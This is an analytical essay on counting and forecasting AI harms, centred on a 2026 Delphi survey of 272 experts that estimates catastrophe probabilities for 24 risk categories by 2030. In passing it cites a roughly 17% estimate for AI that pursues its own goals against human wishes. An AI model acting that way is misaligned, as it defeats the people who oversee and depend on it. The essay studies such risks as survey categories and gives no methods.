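The annual number of reported AI incidents rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index figures cited in *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026). *The Watchtower Imperative* interprets the rise as a sign that companies are releasing AI faster than anyone can make it safe. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, describes a similar increase in the AI Incident Database as evidence that AI's potential for harm has become clearer.

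Both may be right, but a count of reports combines three quantities:

reported incidents = people exposed × chance of harm for each × chance that a harm is reported

The count of recorded incidents rose from 149 in 2023 to 362 in 2025, a factor of 2.43, but these totals alone can't show whether the chance of harm per person rose or fell. That also depends on how many people were exposed and how likely journalists were to report a given harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that the number of people exposed tripled over the same period. If journalists were as likely as before to report a given harm, the chance of harm per person fell by 19%, because 2.43 ÷ 3 = 0.81. If they became twice as likely to report it, the chance fell by about 60%, and if they became half as likely, it rose by 62%.

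The number of people exposed is hard to define. For false medical advice, it is roughly the number of people who ask a chatbot about their health. For fake intimate images, it is closer to everyone whose photograph is online, whether or not they use AI.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. The 362 incidents recorded in 2025 amount to about one for every two million of those users, which is almost certainly far below the true rate of harm. The report describes scams, blackmail and fake intimate images as well documented, but finds that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), the report makes the same point about the vast majority of AI risks, and finds too little evidence even on how to measure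 their severity, prevalence and timing.

The EU's AI Act requires companies whose models pose systemic risk to report serious incidents, which should make incident counts depend less on what interests journalists. But *The Watchtower Imperative* warns that high legal thresholds will keep many cases out of the counts. Researchers could better estimate how often people are harmed by asking a random sample of adults whether, in the past year, anyone had used AI to impersonate them, or whether they had acted on a chatbot's advice and regretted it. Such a survey would reach victims who never spoke to a journalist or the police, but it would still miss people who don't know they were harmed, such as an applicant whom a biased hiring program rejected without explanation.

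## From categories to probabilities: a survey of 272 experts

Counts of past incidents cannot show how much harm each category will cause next, and few researchers who build harm taxonomies have tried to estimate it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026), by a team at MIT and the University of Queensland, is the most direct attempt so far. The team asked 272 experts how severe the harm from each of MIT's 24 subdomains would be by 2030.

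The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously in several rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and may change their own. Anonymity is meant to let them learn from good arguments without deferring to the most senior experts.

### How the survey worked

The team emailed people from its own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached others through professional networks, and posted a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people it invited by the first two routes, 163 took part. The other 109 panelists (40%) presumably came through the networks and the form. To qualify, people needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI risk or governance. Nine panelists said they worked for leading AI companies.

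The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November, participants saw charts of the group's answers along with anonymous comments. Some changed their minds, including one who raised their rating of schools' vulnerability from "minimally" to "highly" after reading the comments. In total, 214 people completed all three rounds.

Experts rated severity only for the risks they claimed to know about, so no estimate comes from all 272. Lack of transparency had the most self-declared experts, with 163. False information had 71 and environmental harm had 34.

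For each risk, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of severity. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, defined each level for ten areas of harm. The table shows three of these areas.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Toxic or malicious content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Moderately offensive at most |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Hate speech, or harmful misinformation that affects thousands |
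| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Targeted harassment or incitement to violence |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Coordinated attacks or mass radicalisation |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Breakdown of society, or of truth and trust worldwide |

The other seven areas are infrastructure, property, the environment, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. If a risk could do several kinds of harm, the experts had to rate it at the highest level that applied. A risk therefore counts as catastrophic if it reaches the bottom row of the table in any one area.

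The experts did this twice, once for each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short and accept that experts may have imagined quite different policies.

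### What the experts estimated

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%.

Saeri and colleagues ranked the risks by mean severity, which multiplies each level's number, from 1 to 5, by its share of the points. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of an expert who assigns 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 points to the five levels, starting from negligible. The mean severity is then 2.55. These five risks came top:

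| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (unsafe haste in an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

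Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) presents these five risks as the most likely to cause catastrophe, but a ranking by that measure would be different. The panel put the chance of catastrophe at about 17% for AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes and about 14% for governance failure, both higher than the 12.8% for false information. False information made the top five because experts gave so many points to the levels just below catastrophe.

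The intervals show how much an average might change with a different set of similar experts, but not how wrong such experts might be as a group. The interval for false information also includes 10%, so a different set of experts might not have put it among the 18. Saeri and colleagues use 10% only as a reference level and warn that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across it.

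It is also unclear what the 12.8% refers to. MIT defines this category as false information that AI systems spread inadvertently, and has a separate category for disinformation campaigns. But experts who explained their ratings for false information wrote about scams, wartime propaganda and governments that stay in power by lying. One who disagreed argued that the extra harm is limited because people already believe many falsehoods from sources such as television news. This resembles Simon and Altay's argument about elections. The figure therefore seems to mix inadvertent errors with deliberate deception, and the evidence from the 2024 elections cannot confirm or refute it.

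The survey also covered direction to some extent. Experts rated AI users and affected members of the public as the most vulnerable, and providers of computing and data as the least. They held developers of general-purpose AI and governments most responsible for reducing the risks. These ratings distinguish people by role but not by race, age or income, so they don't help predict which job applicants a hiring model will reject.

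### Eighteen risks of 10%

If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%

Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer a high overall probability in this way. They did not ask the experts how likely at least one catastrophe was, and they expect catastrophes to be correlated. In MIT Sloan's press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), they add that the categories overlap and that the figures should not be combined into one.

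The overlap could be large, because a single event could make four forecasts come true. Suppose terrorists use an AI system to design a virus that kills two million people. This would be a catastrophe from both AI-enabled weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the developer had rushed the system out to beat a rival, and no regulator had checked it, competitive dynamics and governance failure would have contributed too.

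The list mixes risks with their causes, a problem Eticas complained about in taxonomies generally. Some panellists noticed this. One called competitive dynamics "upstream" of many other risks. Another thought that lack of transparency did little harm by itself and mattered mainly because it made other risks worse.

If the categories overlapped completely, the chance of at least one catastrophe would equal that of the most likely category, 21.5%. The panel's averages therefore imply an overall chance between 21.5% and 100%. Even 21.5% within five years would be alarming if each category's figure could be taken literally.

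### How the format could raise small probabilities

An earlier section described partition dependence, the tendency of people's probabilities to drift toward an equal share for every option. With five levels of severity, an equal share is 20%. Suppose an expert believes that a catastrophe has a 1% chance, and the pull toward equal shares has a strength of 30%. The expert would report:

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 1% = 6.7%

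With ten levels, the same expert would report 3.7%. This example only illustrates how the format could matter, because nobody has measured the pull among these experts. Some of them clearly resisted it. One gave only 0.1% to negligible and minor harm from disinformation, whereas a 30% pull would keep every answer at 6% or more.

Such a bias would affect the lowest figures most. With a 30% pull, a reported 12.8% would reflect a belief of 9.7%, but a reported 21.5% would reflect a belief of 22.1%, because the pull lowers anything above 20%. The claim that every risk has at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe is therefore more doubtful than the figures at the top of the table.

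The AI welfare category gives another reason to doubt that claim. It concerns possible harm to AI systems themselves, which none of the ten areas of harm covers. Saeri and colleagues left it out of their main charts because experts had found the question hard to apply. One panellist was more than 99.999% sure that the risk as described was nothing. Yet it is one of the 24 categories that averaged at least 5%, even with mitigations. Some experts may have had good reasons for their estimates, such as the damage people could do if they wrongly came to believe that chatbots suffer. But if experts still averaged at least 5% on a question this confusing, a similar figure for another risk may not mean much.

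To settle the matter, researchers could give half of a panel the same five levels and the other half a version that splits "catastrophic" in two, for example at ten million deaths. If the two parts together got clearly more points than the single level, the format would be inflating the answers.

The results also depend on how researchers combine answers. Saeri and colleagues report ordinary averages, which a few high estimates can raise a lot, and their experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe. Six forecasters from Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, estimated the chance of an AI disaster at 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The ordinary average of these estimates is 17.3%. Samotsvety used a geometric mean (apparently of the odds), which reduces the influence of high estimates, and got 9.7%.

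### What counts as a catastrophe

Axios opens its article with one-in-five odds that AI will acquire the abilities of a dangerous weapon or do enough damage to kill millions of people. The full definition, which the article gives only later, also includes a financial loss of $100 billion, even if nobody dies.

These two thresholds are far apart. The Manifold prediction market question *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts each death as $10 million of damage. At that rate, a million deaths would equal $10 trillion, or 100 times the survey's financial threshold. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even in a society that was flourishing overall.

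Experts also seem to have disagreed about whether the threshold referred to a single disaster or to a total over five years. Some divided $100 billion by five and wrote that AI-enabled scams or cyberattacks already cost more than $20 billion a year. On that reading, a catastrophe is already under way and the right answer is close to 100%. An expert who had a single new disaster in mind might reasonably answer 1%. If one expert in ten gave the first answer and the rest gave the second, the average would be 10.9%, although nobody on the panel believed that the chance was anywhere near 10%. (The proportions are invented.)

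The financial scale also has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. When six experts tried out the survey, "catastrophic" began at $10 billion. They thought this too low, partly because some risks already cost more than that each year, so the researchers raised it to $100 billion. But they left the top of "severe" at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level. One panellist asked which level to choose for such a loss. The researchers decided against adding a sixth level because it would have made the survey more demanding, but they could have closed the gap by extending "severe" to $100 billion.

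### Harms that the scale leaves out

None of the ten areas is named for psychological or epistemic harm. The researchers wrote that they wanted a scale that could also apply to psychological harm, and MIT's incident tracker, which uses the same CSET framework, has separate types for psychological and epistemic harm. The survey comes closest to epistemic harm in the worst level of toxic or malicious content, a worldwide breakdown of truth and trust. The lower levels describe hate speech, harassment and radicalisation. The survey has no obvious place for a population that slowly becomes less well informed.

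In the survey, emotional dependence on chatbots counts mainly if somebody dies or loses money. A single death is enough for "substantial" harm, and some panellists cited suicides when they explained their ratings. An expert would have to guess the level of harm if a million people withdrew from their friends because of a chatbot but none of them died, or if students learned less because a chatbot did their work.

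This may be why overreliance, the category that includes emotional dependence, came 20th out of 24 in severity. It came eighth when all the experts chose up to three risks that concerned them most. About 22% chose disinformation, and about as many chose the loss of consensus reality, which put both among the top five concerns. One panellist chose overreliance because it "evolves silently" and would be hard to reverse, but the severity scale takes little account of whether harm can be undone, except for environmental damage.

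Saeri and colleagues suggest two explanations for the difference in rankings. People may have picked risks outside their own field that they had heard a lot about, or they may have cared about harms that the scale doesn't capture. The published data could help separate these explanations. If the 111 experts on overreliance also often chose it as a top concern but rated its severity low, unfamiliarity could not explain the difference. Until somebody checks, a company would be unwise to cite overreliance's 20th place as a reason to stop testing for it.

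The researchers acknowledge another disadvantage for harms that build up slowly. Experts may give more points to harms they can easily picture, and a cyberattack that costs $100 billion is easier to picture than a gradual social change that does as much damage.

### How high would the figures be without AI?

Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, announced the survey in an online forum post, *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026). In a comment, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they would hardly change, he wrote, AI might not have increased the risks, and people might associate it with every risk simply because it is becoming part of almost everything.

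The quantity he was asking about is:

risk added by AI = chance of catastrophe with AI − chance without it

The survey asked how likely each level of harm was to occur "from" a risk, which left unclear whether experts should report the total chance of the harm or only the part added by AI. Suppose the chance of a $100 billion cyberattack is 21% with AI and would have been 17% without it (the second figure is invented). One expert could report 21%, while another could report 4%, for the four percentage points that AI adds.

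A panellist raised the same problem with an example from medicine. Some formulas for estimating kidney function overestimate it in certain groups of patients, who are then less likely to receive a transplant. One could compare these formulas with a more accurate but expensive blood test. But some patients' insurance might not cover that test, so without the formula they might have had no test at all. The harm looks larger when the formulas are compared with the blood test than when they are compared with no test.

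Environmental harm may be the clearest case. On average, experts gave it a 12% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations, as high as for weapons and cyberattacks. One panellist who chose it as a top concern wrote that the risk was already severe before AI added to it. If a few of the 34 experts in this category estimated the chance of ecological disaster from any cause, not just AI, they could have raised the average substantially.

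The baseline also matters for the researchers' main policy argument. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey's public page, says that most established frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, made the comparison with nuclear power and aviation. However, an engineer assessing a dam estimates the chance that that dam will fail, not the chance of a flood from any cause, so the comparison works only if the experts reported the risk that AI adds. Even then, the comparison is imperfect, because a catastrophe at a nuclear plant would usually mean something worse than a large financial loss.

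### What forecasters say

The researchers chose specialists in AI risk because they thought general forecasters lacked the knowledge to compare 24 technical categories. They accept that this may have made the probabilities less accurate. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do, and each expert rated the subjects they had chosen to work on. Earlier research also found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) do.

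In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought superforecasters and specialists together. It defined an AI catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. The superforecasters put the probability of one by 2030 at 0.01%, and the specialists put it at 0.35%. The Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the specialists' figure and more than 2,000 times the superforecasters'.

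Much of the gap must come from the definition, since the tournament required 800 times as many deaths and did not count financial losses. But the two exercises were also three years apart, and AI progressed rapidly in that time, so the effect of the definition alone is unknown. The choice of respondents clearly matters too, because specialists gave a figure 35 times that of the superforecasters in the same year and with the same definition.

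Past accuracy doesn't show which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of 172 tournament questions whose answers are now known. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. But participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

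None of those 38 questions concerned harm from AI. Some forecasts about specific harms exist, and their definitions are much closer to the Delphi survey's than the tournament's definition was.

| Forecast | Threshold | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, January 2025 | 100 deaths or $1 billion, from an AI malfunction before 2032 | 75% |
| Metaculus, December 2024 | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, from an AI malfunction before 2032 | 25% |
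| Manifold, October 2025 | $1 billion from one incident, by the end of 2030 | 71% |
| Delphi panel, late 2025 | 1 million deaths, $100 billion or similar harm by 2030, from dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |

Saeri and colleagues cite the second of these, Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, as evidence that their estimates agree with those on forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. This evidence is weak because the question had only 36 forecasters and a thousand deaths would be enough to count, a thousandth of the survey's threshold. The question also requires a malfunction. *Probability of AI caused disaster* explains that this rules out disasters in which a person ordered the AI to do harm or negligently failed to monitor it, so most of what the Delphi panel rated under weapons, cyberattacks and fraud would not count.

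The lower threshold also comes from Metaculus, where 135 people had forecast on it. Both questions have the same deadline and require a malfunction, but forecasters gave one three times the probability of the other. A percentage chance that AI will cause a "disaster" therefore means little without the threshold.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a more recent survey, found that in May and June 2026 both specialists and superforecasters thought it more likely than not that AI would cause a major event with many deaths by 2050. Because this question has a later deadline and counts only deaths, the result can't confirm the Delphi figures for 2030.

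Most of the forecasts about specific harms cannot be scored yet. The earliest deadline in Manifold's question was the end of 2025, and traders gave an 8% probability that the event would happen by then. But one outcome can't show whether 8% was a good estimate. That would take dozens of similar questions, to see whether about 8% of such events occur.

### Scoring the survey in 2030

The survey's forecasts run until September 2030. To score them, judges would first have to settle several questions that the experts answered in different ways:

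1. Does the threshold refer to one event or to all the losses over five years?
2. Where does a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion belong?
3. How much of a loss must be due to AI?
4. If one event fits several categories, does it count in all of them?
5. Which scenario took place? If governments introduce strong new rules, the forecasts for business as usual no longer apply.

Existing prediction markets offer some useful wording. One Manifold question requires that the incident would not have happened without the AI system. Another, *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, requires AI to be the primary cause and the harm to occur within three days, which excludes losses that build up over years. *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?*, also on Manifold, relies on official reports or articles by major news organisations, which makes scoring easier but would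 miss deaths that nobody had traced to AI.

These rules work best for deaths and money. For "authoritarian lock-in" or the loss of privacy worldwide, someone would have to make a judgement. *Long list of AI questions* proposes a "resolution council" to decide questions too vague for a fixed rule. The council should write down its standards well before 2030. Otherwise its members might decide what counts as a breakdown of trust after seeing which answer would make the forecasts look right.

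If the judges find after five years that none of the 18 risks has caused a catastrophe, that might show very little about who was right, because the risks may not be independent. If they were independent, a person who gave each risk a 10% chance would have given this result a 15% chance, and a person who gave each 1% would have given it 83%. The result would then favour the second person by more than five to one. But if all 18 risks depended on the same underlying event, the two probabilities would be 90% and 99%, and the result would hardly favour either person.

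The lower levels of severity would provide a better test, because harms of that size are common enough to observe. Experts' forecasts could be scored with the ranked probability score. For each level, it takes the total probability an expert gave to that level and those below it, and compares this with 1 if the actual harm was at or below that level, or 0 if it was higher. The score is the sum of the squared differences, so lower is better. Suppose an expert gave fraud 5, 10, 30, 35 and 20 points, from the lowest level to the highest, and the harm turned out to be "severe", the fourth level. The expert would score 0.27, compared with 0.60 for someone who gave every level 20 points.

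Because the survey's data is public, researchers could calculate such a score for each anonymous expert as well as for the panel. They could then check whether the experts who gave catastrophe a high probability had judged the smaller harms better or worse than the other experts had. Doing this in 2030 would require reliable annual estimates of what AI-enabled fraud, cyberattacks and false information had cost since 2025, and somebody would have to start collecting those figures well before then.
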